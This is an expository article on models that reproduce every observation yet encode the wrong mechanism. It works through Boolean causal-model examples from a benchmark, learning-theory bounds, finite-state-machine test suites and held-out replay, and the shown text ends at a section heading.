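# Models that fit every observation but have the wrong mechanism

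## What it means to fit every observation with the wrong mechanism

Scientists and engineers often work out a system's rules from records of its behaviour. A biologist modelling a gene network may use measurements of cells to infer which proteins switch a gene on, and a program synthesis tool may write a program to match a list of example inputs and outputs. The resulting model can reproduce every record and still contain a wrong rule. The mistake shows only when the system enters a situation the records don't cover. The same problem arises in causal discovery, which tries to recover cause and effect from data.

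### A rule that matched every training row

One example is small enough to check by hand. Batzoglou (2026), in *ReplaySCM*, generated artificial systems of six to ten on/off variables, recorded how each system behaved, and asked language models to write down the rules. In one problem GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model of early 2026, had to find the mechanism for a variable named X5. A mechanism is the rule by which the values of some variables determine the value of another in the system that produced the data. The true one was

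`(iff (and X3 X6) (or X4 X7))`

and GPT-5.4 returned two clauses joined by `or`. Clause A was

`(and X3 (or X4 (iff X6 X7)))`

and clause B was

`(and X6 (not (or X3 X4 X7)))`

The operator comes first in this notation, and `iff` outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal. Under the true rule, X5 is 1 when "X3 and X6 are both 1" and "at least one of X4 and X7 is 1" are both true or both false. Under GPT-5.4's formula, X5 is 1 if either of two clauses holds. Clause A holds when X3 is 1 and either X4 is 1 or X6 equals X7. Clause B holds when X6 is 1 and X3, X4 and X7 are all 0.

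Both formulas express Boolean functions, whose inputs and output can only be 0 or 1. A configuration is one assignment of values to the inputs. Four inputs have 2⁴ = 16 configurations, so a truth table, which lists the output for every configuration, needs 16 rows to fully specify each function.

| X3 X4 X6 X7 | X3 and X6 | X4 or X7 | True X5 | Clause A | Clause B | GPT-5.4's X5 | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
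| 0000 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | differ |
| 0001 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 0010 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| 0011 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 0100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 0101 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 0110 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 0111 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 1000 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| 1001 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 1010 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 1011 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
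| 1100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | differ |
| 1101 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | differ |
| 1110 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| 1111 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |

The formulas agree on 13 configurations and disagree on 0000, 1100 and 1101.

X5 is one part of a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with one rule for each variable that depends on others. The model takes the values of its root variables as given. It also determines what happens under an intervention, which sets a variable to a chosen value from outside, replacing that variable's own rule and leaving the other rules in force. *How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why* (2025) follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in giving the Boolean version of this definition, with deterministic functions for the rules and a modified model for each intervention.

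A parent of X5 is a variable whose value can change the output of X5's rule. X2 appears in the formula `(or X1 (and X2 (not X2)))`, but it is not a parent because flipping it never changes the result. The true rule and GPT-5.4's answer give X5 the same four parents, so GPT-5.4 correctly identified everything X5 depends on, even though Batzoglou withheld the causal order of the variables in this problem. GPT-5.4's rule combines the four values incorrectly, but a benchmark that checked only which variables influence X5 would not detect this error.

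### Why the training data could not expose the error

ReplaySCM divides its data into worlds. Each world is a table of observations made under one particular intervention or under none. Batzoglou's evaluator checks a submitted model by running it on each row. It copies the recorded values of the root variables, holds any variables under intervention at their assigned values, and computes the rest from the submitted rules. A model is train-exact if it exactly reproduces every scored training observation, as GPT-5.4's did.

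The error appeared in a withheld world whose intervention set X2, X3 and X6 row by row. In one row, all four parents of X5 were 0. The true rule outputs 1 for 0000, but GPT-5.4's rule outputs 0. This mistake contributed to the model failing a quarter of its withheld worlds. Batzoglou reports that 0000 never occurred in the training rows for X5.

Batzoglou does not discuss 1100 and 1101, but the exact fit implies that neither appeared in a scored training row. If 1100 had appeared, the row would record X5 = 0, because the simulator applies the true rule without error. GPT-5.4's model computes X5 from its own values for the four parents, which equal the recorded values because the model is train-exact. Its formula would therefore output 1, but a train-exact model has no errors on scored observations. The same reasoning excludes 1101, for which the true rule also gives 0 and the formula gives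 1. The argument does not apply to rows in which an intervention set X5 itself. X5's rule is not used in those rows and the evaluator does not score X5, so any of the three configurations may have occurred there.

GPT-5.4's formula and the true rule for X5 disagree in three cases, all with X6 = 0. When X3 and X4 are both 1, the true value of X5 equals X6, but the formula outputs 1 whatever X6 is. When X3, X4 and X7 are all 0, the true rule outputs 1 whatever X6 is, but the formula requires X6 = 1. Because the formula fits every scored training row, X6 must have been 1 in any scored training row where either pattern appeared. The formula drops a condition that always held in the first pattern and adds one that always held in the second, so neither change affected its fit to the training rows.

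A model like this is a shortcut solution, meaning a train-exact model that differs from the true mechanism on some configuration absent from the training data. Batzoglou uses "shortcut" more narrowly, for wrong formulas of at most five nodes, where each operator and each occurrence of a variable counts as a node. ReplaySCM's generator adds worlds to eliminate most of these before the problem is given to a language model. GPT-5.4's formula for X5 has fifteen nodes, against seven in the true rule, so a search for such short formulas would not have examined it. This case was not unusual, since fewer than half of GPT-5.4's train-exact answers to problems with a hidden variable order reproduced every withheld world.

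### Training error and noise

Many wrong models don't fit even the training data. In another ReplaySCM problem, GPT-5.4 used X1 as an input to X2, although X1 lies downstream of X2 in the true system. The substitution looked reasonable on many rows because X1 correlates with one of X2's real inputs. But the submission reproduced only 56 percent of the training worlds, so anyone with the training data could have rejected it without a new experiment. Checking the X5 answer against the training data would not have revealed its error.

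Noise is a different source of trouble. In the general form of a structural causal model, which *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) sets out, each non-root variable obeys an equation

V_j = f_j(PA_j, U_j)

where PA_j stands for the variable's parents and U_j for background influences that the model does not track. Two observations with identical parent values can then differ. Even the correct rule, if it has only the parents to go on, will miss some observations, and a model that hits all of them has probably fitted accidents of the sample. This is overfitting in its familiar sense, and a perfect score on noisy data is a reason for suspicion.

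The rules in ReplaySCM have no background term, so the same parent values always give X5 the same value unless an intervention sets it. The true model therefore also fits the data exactly, so an exact fit is not a sign that a model is wrong.

Because the data have no noise, a single row at 0010 is enough to establish how X5 behaves there. More rows at 0010 would sharpen the estimate if there were noise, but here they add nothing. Only a row at 0000, 1100 or 1101 can distinguish GPT-5.4's rule from the true one.

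### Fit, function and structure

Someone who calls a model "right" may be claiming any of three things:

- The model fits the data.
- The model computes the same function as the system, so that the two agree on every configuration, including those nobody has observed.
- The model has the same internal structure as the system, and reaches each output through the same intermediate steps.

If the data are noiseless, a model with the right structure computes the right function, and a model that computes the right function fits every observation. But a model can fit every observation without computing the right function, and it can compute the right function with the wrong structure.

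Troitzsch's *Validating Simulation Models* uses a similar distinction, which Bernard Zeigler published in 1985. A model has replicative validity if it matches data already collected, predictive validity if it matches data before anyone has collected them, and structural validity if it both reproduces the behaviour and "truly reflects the way in which the real system operates". Replicative validity is fit, and structural validity is close to sameness of structure. Predictive validity is weaker than computing the same function, because the new data may consist entirely of configurations that have occurred before. For example, GPT-5.4's rule for X5 would have predicted any number of new rows correctly as long as none of them showed 0000, 1100 or 1101.

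A model can closely match observed behaviour and still have a large error in its mechanism. In *Tests of Model Behavior That Can Detect Structural Flaws*, Barlas built an artificial epidemic, treated it as the real system, and wrote deliberately flawed models of it. In the "real" epidemic, immunity wears off and people return to the susceptible population, which produces recurring waves of infection. One of the flawed models assumed permanent immunity. Barlas raised its rate of population growth until newcomers supplied enough susceptible people to produce very similar waves, and the model passed the standard comparisons with the observed behaviour. When population growth was switched off, the real system kept oscillating around a constant level, while the flawed model produced a single rise and fall. Barlas calls such a match "right behavior for the wrong reasons". Because the simulation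 included random variation, the two curves only resembled each other, and closer measurement might have exposed the flaw. It could not have done so in the X5 case, where the fit was already exact.

Troitzsch gives an example from real records. In the 1950s most of the roughly 150 grammar schools in the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate had a largely male or a largely female staff, and by the early 1970s the staffs were mixed. A simulation reproduced the shift from three assumptions: men and women had equal overall chances of filling vacancies, men stayed in their jobs about twice as long, and women went somewhat more often to schools where women already taught. The actual cause was that most small towns could not afford separate schools for boys and girls, so the pupils mixed, and then the staffs did too. Troitzsch calls the simulation's result "a nice prediction (or at least retrodiction),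 but a poor explanation". The simulation cannot show what would have happened if the towns had kept separate schools, because it has no variable for whether boys and girls were taught separately.

A model can also compute the right function by an unfamiliar route. In another ReplaySCM problem the true rule for X3 was

`(xor (and X5 X7) (or X4 X6))`

where `xor`, applied to two inputs, outputs 1 when they differ. Grok 4, a model from the company xAI, returned a longer formula that treats the two values of X7 separately. When X7 is 0, its output is that of `(or X4 X6)`. When X7 is 1, its output is that of

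`(not (or (and X5 X4) (and X5 X6) (not (or X5 X4 X6))))`

Written out in full, Grok 4's formula for X3 has 22 nodes, while the true rule has 7. If X7 is 0, both formulas reduce to `(or X4 X6)`. If X7 is 1, both output 1 when exactly one of X5 and `(or X4 X6)` is 1. Grok 4's formula expresses this by ruling out the cases where both terms are 1 or neither is. The formulas therefore agree on all 16 configurations of X4, X5, X6 and X7, so no experiment on those variables could distinguish them. Batzoglou leaves open whether Grok 4's complete model matches the true system beyond the tested worlds, but the two cases show that its formula for X3 does.

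In ReplaySCM, the simulated system has nothing between the parents and X3, so the mechanism is just the function, and whether Grok 4's rule has the wrong structure has no answer. The question becomes meaningful when a system has working parts that someone can probe or remove.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied such a system, a very small neural network they had trained to compute the XOR of two inputs. The network gave the correct output for all four possible input pairs, which established its function but left its structure uncertain. The researchers counted 56 formulas that compute XOR using AND, OR and negation with parse trees at most three levels deep. They then tested every possible sub-network and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. Each of these could be interpreted as an arrangement of logic gates in about 536 ways on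 average.

Interventions inside the network also failed to identify a single algorithm. Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms and checked whether changing an intermediate value in the algorithm had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding neurons. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 distinct ways of matching their steps to neurons. These are toy networks, and some of the interpretations may differ in ways few people would care about. Méloux and colleagues also allow that several incompatible explanations may work equally well if the aim is only to predict or control the network. But a complete and correct truth table was not enough to determine which steps the network actually takes.

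## Why unseen configurations leave several mechanisms possible

### Counting the functions that fit

A rule with k on/off inputs has 2^k configurations and can output 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2^(2^k) possible Boolean functions. That is 16 for two inputs, 256 for three and 65,536 for four. In noiseless data, the first row at a given configuration eliminates half of the functions that still fit. If u configurations never appear, the data don't constrain their outputs, so 2^u functions fit every row.

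*Is Learning Feasible?* (Chan, 2020) gives an example with three binary inputs, where six of the eight possible configurations are observed. The output is 1 at 001, 010 and 100, and 0 at 000, 011 and 101. The rule could be "exactly one input is 1", which gives 0 at both missing configurations, 110 and 111. It could also be "an odd number of inputs are 1", which gives 0 at 110 but 1 at 111. Two less simple functions, which output 1 at 110, also fit all six observations. Averaged over all four functions, any guess about a missing configuration is right half the time. No-free-lunch theorems generalize this kind of result.

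In the ReplaySCM problem about X5, the scored training rows lacked at least three configurations of the four parents: 0000, 1100 and 1101. So at least 2^3 = 8 functions of those parents fit the data, including the true rule and GPT-5.4's formula. A train-exact program always exists for noiseless data. Kanade (2017), in *Consistent Learners, Occam's Razor*, describes one that stores every example it has seen and outputs 0 for anything else. On the three missing configurations, this lookup table would have done better than GPT-5.4, because the true X5 is 0 at both 1100 and 1101. That would have been luck, since a default of 1 would have been right only at 0000.

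### How a restricted language shrinks the set

The consistent set contains every model in the allowed language that fits the given data exactly. If the language can express every function, the set contains 2^u functions, where u is the number of unseen configurations. If it can't, the set is often far smaller. Suppose the language allows only conjunctions, which join some of the inputs, or their negations, with `and`. Each input can appear plain, negated or not at all, so Kanade counts 3^n conjunctions of n inputs. For four inputs, that gives 81 conjunctions, compared with 65,536 possible functions.

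A small case with inputs A, B and C shows the effect. These inputs allow 27 conjunctions, including the empty one, which always outputs 1.

| Row added (ABC) | Output | Conjunctions that still fit | Functions that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 27 | 256 |
| 110 | 1 | 8 | 128 |
| 111 | 1 | 4 | 64 |
| 100 | 0 | 2 | 32 |
| 010 | 0 | 1 | 16 |

After four rows, `(and A B)` is the only conjunction that still fits, so restricting the rules to conjunctions determines the four unseen rows of the truth table. If the true rule is a conjunction, four rows are enough to identify it. But `(iff A B)` also fits all four rows, and if that is the true rule, `(and A B)` is wrong at 000 and 001. A fifth observation at 000 would then show an output of 1, and no conjunction would fit. When no rule in a language fits the observations, as with conjunctions and Chan's six rows, the language is too narrow,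 but finding exactly one rule that fits is not evidence that the language is wide enough.

ReplaySCM's language has the operators `not`, `and`, `or`, `xor` and `iff`. Together they can express every Boolean function, so the choice of operators does not rule out any Boolean mechanism. Only another limit, such as one on formula length or the number of parents, would reduce the set of possible mechanisms.

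In program synthesis the unrestricted set is usually infinite. Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Introduction to Inductive Synthesis*, gives the example of a program that must turn the list [1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8] into [8,7,6,5,4,3,2,1]. Infinitely many Python programs do this. Solar-Lezama then defines a small language with a few operations, among them sorting, joining lists, taking part of a list and recursion. In that language the shortest program that matches the example is the correct one:

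`recursive(in[0 + 1, len(in)]) + in[0, 0]`

It reverses everything after the first item and then puts the first item at the end. Even so, the single example doesn't settle the matter without the preference for the shortest program. The same language also contains

`recursive(sort(in)[0 + 1, len(in)]) + sort(in)[0, 0]`

which sorts a list in descending order. The example list was already in ascending order, so both programs produce the required output. On [3,1,2] the first returns [2,1,3] and the second returns [3,2,1]. Such an input is a separating test, meaning an input or intervention on which two train-exact models give different outputs. Solar-Lezama accordingly treats a well-designed language as a help, and holds that the problem remains underspecified and that a synthesiser still has to rank the programs that fit.

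### How many rows it takes to see every configuration

Collecting more rows is the obvious way to fill the gaps. Suppose each row draws its configuration independently, with all 2^k equally likely. One row misses a particular configuration with probability 1 - 2^-k, and m rows all miss it with probability (1 - 2^-k)^m. Adding this up over all the configurations gives the expected number still unseen:

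2^k (1 - 2^-k)^m

For k = 4 and m = 40, the expected number of unseen configurations is 16 × (15/16)^40, or about 1.2, if the rows are drawn independently and uniformly. Even with 2.5 times as many rows as configurations, all sixteen appear only about 24 percent of the time.

| Inputs | Configurations | Functions | Expected unseen after 40 rows | Rows that bring the expected number to 0.05 or less |
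|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 0.04 | 39 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 1.2 | 90 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion | 9.0 | 204 |
| 6 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10^19 | 34 | 455 |

The chance that any configuration is missing can't exceed the expected number missing, so the number of rows in the last column is also enough for a 95 percent chance of complete coverage. That number slightly more than doubles with each extra input.

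### A variable that copies another

Real data usually do worse than this, because the inputs to a rule depend on each other. Take the extreme case, in which X2's own rule is to copy X1. Passive observation then shows the pair (X1, X2) only at 00 and 11. If Y is 0 at 00 and 1 at 11, four rules for Y fit:

| Rule for Y | 00 | 11 | 01 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
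| `(and X1 X2)` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `(or X1 X2)` | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

More passive observations cannot distinguish these rules. If a rule has four inputs, including X1 and X2, eight of the sixteen configurations never occur, so at least 2^8 = 256 functions fit a million passive rows as well as they fit a hundred.

Intervening on X2 distinguishes the candidate mechanisms. Setting X2 to 0 in a row where X1 is 1 produces the configuration 10. If Y is then 1, only `X1` and `(or X1 X2)` remain, and setting X2 to 1 in a row where X1 is 0 decides between them. Setting X1 alone doesn't help, because X2's rule still makes it copy X1.

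### The finite-class learning bound

Learning theory has a standard bound on how many rows are enough for any finite set H of candidate rules. A rule is called bad if it is wrong on a fraction ε or more of the rows that the data source produces. Kanade proves the bound in three steps.

1. A bad rule agrees with the truth on one random row with probability at most 1 - ε. It agrees on m independent rows with probability at most (1 - ε)^m, which is no more than e^(-εm).
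2. H contains at most |H| bad rules. The probability that at least one of them fits all m rows is therefore at most |H| e^(-εm).
3. Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

With that many rows, the chance is at least 1 - δ that every rule in H that fits the data has an error below ε. This holds however one chooses among the rules that fit.

For all functions of four inputs, ln|H| = 16 ln 2, or about 11.09. With ε = δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.00, and the bound requires 20 × 14.09, or about 282 rows. If the sixteen configurations are equally likely, each has probability 0.0625, so a function that is wrong on any of them has an error above 0.05. The bound then guarantees, with probability at least 0.95, that any function fitting all the rows matches the whole truth table.

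The coverage table shows by direct counting that 90 rows are enough for the same result. The bound is loose because it adds up a separate probability of failure for each of 65,536 functions. A wrong function can survive only if at least one of the sixteen configurations is missing from the data, so it is enough to add up sixteen probabilities, one for each configuration. Even with ε increased to 1/16, the largest value that still forces the function to be exactly right, the bound requires 226 rows.

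The bound is useful when H is a small part of a large space. Suppose Y could depend on any of nine variables. There are 2^512 functions of nine inputs, and with ε and δ still at 0.05 the bound requires 7,158 rows. If Y is known to have at most four parents, H has at most 126 × 65,536 members (126 ways to pick four variables out of nine, times 65,536 functions for each choice), and the requirement drops to 379 rows. Since 379 rows can't include all 512 configurations, the guarantee depends on the limit on parents. Sample-size results for Boolean networks rely on the same kind of limit.

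However, ε measures error only on the distribution that produced the training rows. Chan makes learning conditional on training and test rows coming from related sources. Suppose the true rule is Y = X1, and X2 copies X1 except when a switch is on, which happens in one row in a thousand. A model that predicts Y from X2 has an error of 0.001, well below the allowed 0.05, and a 75 percent chance of making no mistakes in 282 passive rows. If an experimenter instead sets X2 by tossing a coin, X2 differs from X1 in half the rows, and the model is wrong in those rows. The bound still holds for passive data, but it doesn't cover the experiment, which produces rows from a different distribution.

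Certifying a whole function requires an ε no larger than the probability of the rarest configuration. If that probability is 0.001 for a four-input rule, the bound gives about 14,100 rows, though direct counting shows that about 5,800 are enough. If the probability is zero, as when one input is an exact copy of another, no number of rows is enough.

### When finite data settle a truth table

Finite data can determine a mechanism if the parents are known, the data are noiseless and every configuration of the parents appears in a row where the rule is in use. Then no configuration is unseen (u = 0), and exactly one function fits. The list of parents may include variables that have no influence, but each of these doubles the number of configurations the data must cover.

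Leaving out a true parent is more dangerous. If the missing parent varies freely, two rows will eventually have the same listed inputs but different outputs, which proves an omission if the data are noiseless. But if the missing parent stays constant or always moves with a listed parent, nothing in the table will show that it is missing.

Seeing every configuration of a set of variables is also not enough to identify the mechanism when Y's parents are unknown. Sixteen rows can show every configuration of four binary variables once. If Y might also depend on a fifth binary variable, there are 32 configurations and sixteen of them are unseen, so 2^16 = 65,536 functions of the five variables fit the data.

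Batzoglou tested the effect of coverage by adding training worlds to 100 of the ReplaySCM systems in two stages. The average share of each rule's input configurations that appeared in training rose from 0.8949 to 0.9815 and then to 1. At the starting average, a four-parent rule would lack about 1.7 of its sixteen configurations. After the last stage, every train-exact answer from a language model also reproduced every withheld world. Gaps in the data affected a conventional search program as well. On the full set of hidden-order problems, without the extra worlds, it found train-exact models for 90 percent of the problems, but only about 60 percent of those models reproduced all the withheld worlds.

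The improvement can't be attributed entirely to coverage, because the last stage also added worlds that Batzoglou chose to eliminate particular wrong models. The improvement also doesn't prove that the surviving models are unique, as Batzoglou acknowledges. The audits that led to the added worlds searched for rival models only up to a fixed budget.

### Machines with memory

A truth table has a finite number of rows, but a program or device with memory can receive input sequences of any length, so nobody can try them all. The simplest model of such a device is a finite state machine, which has a finite number of internal states and, at each step, moves to a state that depends on the current state and the input.

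A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare describes a box with two buttons and a light. In an hour of experiments, button 0 turns the light off and button 1 turns it on. A machine with two states explains these results, but so does a machine with about twenty states that contains a combination lock. The second machine behaves the same way until someone enters a particular sequence of twenty pushes, after which the light stays on for good. At one push per second, an hour contains 3,581 runs of twenty consecutive pushes, which cover at most 0.34 percent of the 1,048,576 possible combinations.

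Edward F. Moore proved in 1956 that for any machine and any finite set of experiments on it, there are other machines that would have given the same results but that some further experiment would distinguish from the original. If the longest experiment has N inputs, another machine can match the original for N inputs and behave differently afterwards (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024, *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*).

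Fields (2012) points out in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* that observations can establish a minimum number of states for a machine, but never a maximum. An upper limit has to come from another source, such as a design document or the size of the device's memory. Without one, no algorithm can identify every black-box machine, although a large share can still be identified, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Automata, experiments with*.

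### Test suites for a bounded number of states

With an upper limit, a finite set of tests can be conclusive. M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow showed this independently in the 1970s, and their procedure is now known as the W-method. It starts from a specification, meaning a machine that describes the expected behaviour, and checks whether a black box is equivalent to it. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, give a compact statement. Each test consists of three parts, one after the other:

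- an input word from a state cover, a set of words that between them reach every state of the specification
- any sequence of up to k + 1 further inputs
- a word from a characterisation set, which contains, for any two states that behave differently, a word that reveals the difference

If the black box has at most k more states than the specification and passes every test, the two behave identically on all input sequences. Suppose the specification has n states, all reachable and all different in behaviour. The state cover must then reach n different states in a black box that passes, because the characterisation set tells them apart. The black box has at most k other states, and k further inputs are enough to reach them. The one remaining input tries every transition out of every state, and the final word checks where that transition led.

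Kocsis and colleagues use a four-state machine that accepts a word of a's and b's if its second-to-last letter is a. The empty word, a, aa and ab reach the four states, and the characterisation set contains just the empty word and a. For k = 0 the method yields fourteen different tests, none longer than four letters. Suppose that after abb a faulty copy goes to the state that a should reach. That state and the correct one both reject, so the test abb misses the fault. The test abba catches it, because the faulty copy accepts abba and the specification doesn't. With a fixed starting state, there are 1,048,576 ways to connect four labelled states and choose which ones accept. Every resulting machine that accepts a different set of words from the specification fails at least one of the fourteen tests.

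The number of tests grows exponentially with k, the number of extra states. This machine needs 15 × 2^k - 1 tests, which is 29 for one extra state, 15,359 for ten and almost 16 million for twenty. In general, *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) puts the number of tests on the order of n²|I|^(k+1), where |I| is the number of possible inputs.

Vaandrager and Melse object that a small limit on extra states is rarely realistic, since one additional Boolean variable in a program can double the number of states. They instead assume that every state of the black box lies within k inputs of some state that the state cover reaches. They prove that the W-method's guarantee still holds under this assumption, even though the number of extra states can grow exponentially with k. This helps with faults that create many states close to normal operation. It is little help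 with the box with the light, because the last state of a twenty-push lock is still about nineteen pushes from any state a tester would reach by following the two-state specification.

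## How held-out replay tests a candidate model

The W-method generates its tests from a specification, which someone who has inferred a model from data usually doesn't have. The common substitute is held-out replay: withhold some of the data, finish the model without them, and then run it on the withheld cases. ReplaySCM defines this procedure precisely enough to follow by hand.

### The replay procedure

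Batzoglou's evaluator first checks that it can run the submitted model. The submission must contain a rule for every non-root variable and for no other, and it may mention only variables that appear in the data. Each rule must parse as a formula built from the allowed operators. If the problem disclosed the causal order, each rule may use only variables that come before the one it defines. No variable may depend on itself, directly or through others. The evaluator never repairs a faulty formula, and an invalid submission scores zero.

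The evaluator then runs a valid model on every row of every world. As in the X5 problem, variables under intervention take their assigned values and the remaining roots take their recorded ones. The evaluator computes the other variables, parents before children. When a rule depends on a computed parent, it uses the computed value, even if the record shows a different one. The evaluator compares only the computed values with the record, because the others match it automatically. The model's replay of a world is exact if every computed value in every row matches the record.

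### A three-variable example

Suppose a system has a root variable A and two rules, B = A and C = `(not B)`, and A happens to be 0 throughout the training data. In the passive world, every row has A = 0, B = 0, C = 1. In a second training world, the experimenter sets B to 1, so every row has A = 0, B = 1, C = 0.

A candidate with the correct rule for C and the rule B = `(and A (not A))`, which always outputs 0, is train-exact. It gives B = 0 and C = 1 in the passive world, and in the second world it only has to compute C.

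A withheld world sets A to 1. In the true system, B becomes 1 and C becomes 0. In replay, the candidate computes B = 0 and then passes that 0 to its rule for C, which outputs 1.

One-step prediction is easier to pass. It computes each variable from the recorded values of its parents, so the rule for C receives the true B = 1 and outputs 0.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 1 (set) | 1 | 0 |
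| Replay | 1 (set) | 0, wrong | 1, wrong |
| One-step prediction | 1 (set) | 0, wrong | 0, right |

One-step prediction is better for locating the fault, because only the bad rule gives a bad output. Replay is closer to how people use a causal model, because someone predicting the effect of setting A to 1 has no recorded value of B to feed in.

A downstream variable can also be correct despite an upstream error. The rule C = `(not (or A B))` fits the training data too, and in replay it would output the correct C = 0 even though B is wrong. Checking only C would miss the error, which is a reason to compare every computed variable.

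For an acyclic model, one-step prediction and replay always agree on whether a fully recorded row is completely right. If every one-step prediction is right, the first variable that replay computes is right, so the next rule receives true values, and the same holds for each later rule. Conversely, if replay gets every variable right, its rules received the recorded values, so the one-step predictions are right too. The methods differ in how much partial credit they give and how they treat cycles. For example, the rules B = `(not C)` and C = `(not B)` make perfect one-step predictions in all three worlds above, although neither rule includes A. But replay can't compute B or C from A = 1, because each rule needs the other's output first, and the acyclicity check rejects them.

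### Which withheld cases are informative

A held-out case can expose a wrong model that fits all the training data exactly only if that model and the true one predict different results for the case. In noiseless data, the two models always predict the same results for a row that repeats the root values and interventions of a training row, so such a row can't expose the wrong model.

Randomly withheld rows come from the same source as the training rows and tend to have the same gaps. In the example, every withheld row would have had A = 0. Even when a configuration does occur from time to time, a random split rarely puts it in the right place. Suppose the modeller withholds a fifth of a set of independent rows, and let y be the chance that a given configuration is absent from that fifth. The training part is four times as large, so the configuration is absent from it with probability y⁴. The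 chance that it appears only among the withheld rows is

y⁴(1 - y)

which is largest at y = 0.8, where it equals 8.2 percent. This limit holds however many rows there are and however common the configuration is. Random rows remain a fair test of a model that people will use only under the conditions that produced the data.

A withheld intervention can produce combinations of values that are missing from passive data. Each ReplaySCM problem has eight withheld worlds, whose interventions the generator keeps out of the training data. Some interventions hold a variable at one value for the whole world, and others assign it a value row by row. But a new intervention isn't necessarily informative. If a withheld world in the example fixed C at 1 and left A at 0, the candidate would only have to compute B, and its answer of 0 would be right.

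A third kind of test withholds combinations of parts that each occur in training, so a failure can't be due to an unfamiliar input symbol or action. Two studies from 2026 built such tests for neural networks that must track a changing state.

### Withheld pairs of inputs

In *A Held-Out Transition-Pair Falsifier for Long-Horizon Non-Abelian State Tracking*, Lee (2026) excluded certain pairs of consecutive inputs from training and required them in the test. The network reads a sequence of symbols that rearrange two separate sets of three objects, then gives the final arrangement. Each set has two input symbols, and together the sets have 6 × 6 = 36 possible arrangements. Training sequences were eight symbols long, and the symbols a0 and a2 were never next to each other. Every test sequence contained both a0 a2 and a2 a0, so a network that had memorised the effect of each adjacent pair in training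 would not have learned the effect of these two.

Lee's network, which converts its internal state to the nearest of the 36 arrangements, was right on all 250 test sequences at every length tested, up to 1,048,576 symbols. Three comparison networks with a similar output stage got 2, 3 and 6 of the 250 right at the longest length, where guessing would get about 7. The banned pair, a0 and a2, was an easy one because they act on different sets, so their order doesn't affect the result. Lee repeated the test with pairs from the same set, where order does matter, and the network again made no errors.

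This is good evidence that Lee's network doesn't rely on memorised pairs, but much weaker evidence that the other networks do. One of them ignores the order of its inputs and could not have solved the task under any split. All three also scored near chance on a separate order-sensitive task with six possible answers, so they may never have learned to track order. The test sequences were at least 512 times as long as the training sequences, and that alone could explain the failures. Lee's network also had extra help in training, including the effect of each single symbol. Lee has released the test but not the core of the network, so others can't yet fully check the main result.

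### Withheld consequences of a constraint

GPT-5.4 could not have deduced X5's value at 0000 from the training data alone. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, withheld only cases whose answers follow from the training data plus a general constraint. Their basic worlds have 1,024 states and a few actions that move between them. In one world, the actions L and R undo each other, so if the training data show that L leads from state 2 to state 1, R must lead from state 1 to state 2. The networks have to learn this constraint from examples. Detkov and Thomson withheld 10 percent of one action's transitions.

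One experiment trained networks on the same paths in two ways. Next-state training supplies the true intermediate state at every step, as one-step prediction does. Compositional training supplies only the starting state and the actions, so the network has to carry its own intermediate result forward, as in replay. The final test was the same for both and consisted of single-step questions.

The two kinds of network differed sharply on three constraints: actions that undo each other, actions whose order doesn't matter, and an action equivalent to two others in succession. Next-state networks got under 1 percent of the withheld transitions right, while compositional networks averaged 96 percent. Making the network larger didn't close the gap. In a world of 8,192 states, a next-state network with ten million parameters fitted every training transition but got 0.1 percent of the withheld ones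 right, against 97 percent for the same network with compositional training. When next-state networks were wrong, 64 percent of their answers were the state that a different action reaches from the same starting point, even though the training data show the two actions leading to different states from almost every starting point.

Training fit did not reveal any of this. In the world with L and R, compositional networks fitted all the training transitions by step 1,200 but didn't reach 50 percent on the withheld ones until step 16,000.

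The training transitions alone don't exclude a world in which the constraint fails at exactly the withheld states. A high score therefore depends on a training method that favours models in which the constraint holds everywhere, and compositional training does this only for some constraints. It failed completely when the constraint was that repeating one action three, four or five times leads back to the start, even when the training paths contained the whole loop. Accuracy also fell as the number of deductions needed rose. In worlds where the order of actions doesn't matter, it was 95 percent for one round of deduction, 49 percent for two and 15 percent for three. Training on longer paths raised accuracy for two and three rounds.

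Detkov and Thomson found a similar gap in language models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, which they trained further on articles about renamed people. On questions about withheld grandparents, the models averaged 81 percent accuracy after training on compositional articles and 0 percent after training on next-state articles. The compositional articles made these questions easier because they contained phrases such as "mother's father" for the same people, so the models mostly had to connect that phrase with "maternal grandfather". When Detkov and Thomson removed the equivalent paths from an abstract world, compositional accuracy dropped from 92 to 50 percent.

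In scanned homes, a route planner that used a next-state network missed 40 percent of the test goals because its plans relied on transitions that don't exist. A planner that used only the observed transitions missed 4 percent.

### What passing eight worlds establishes

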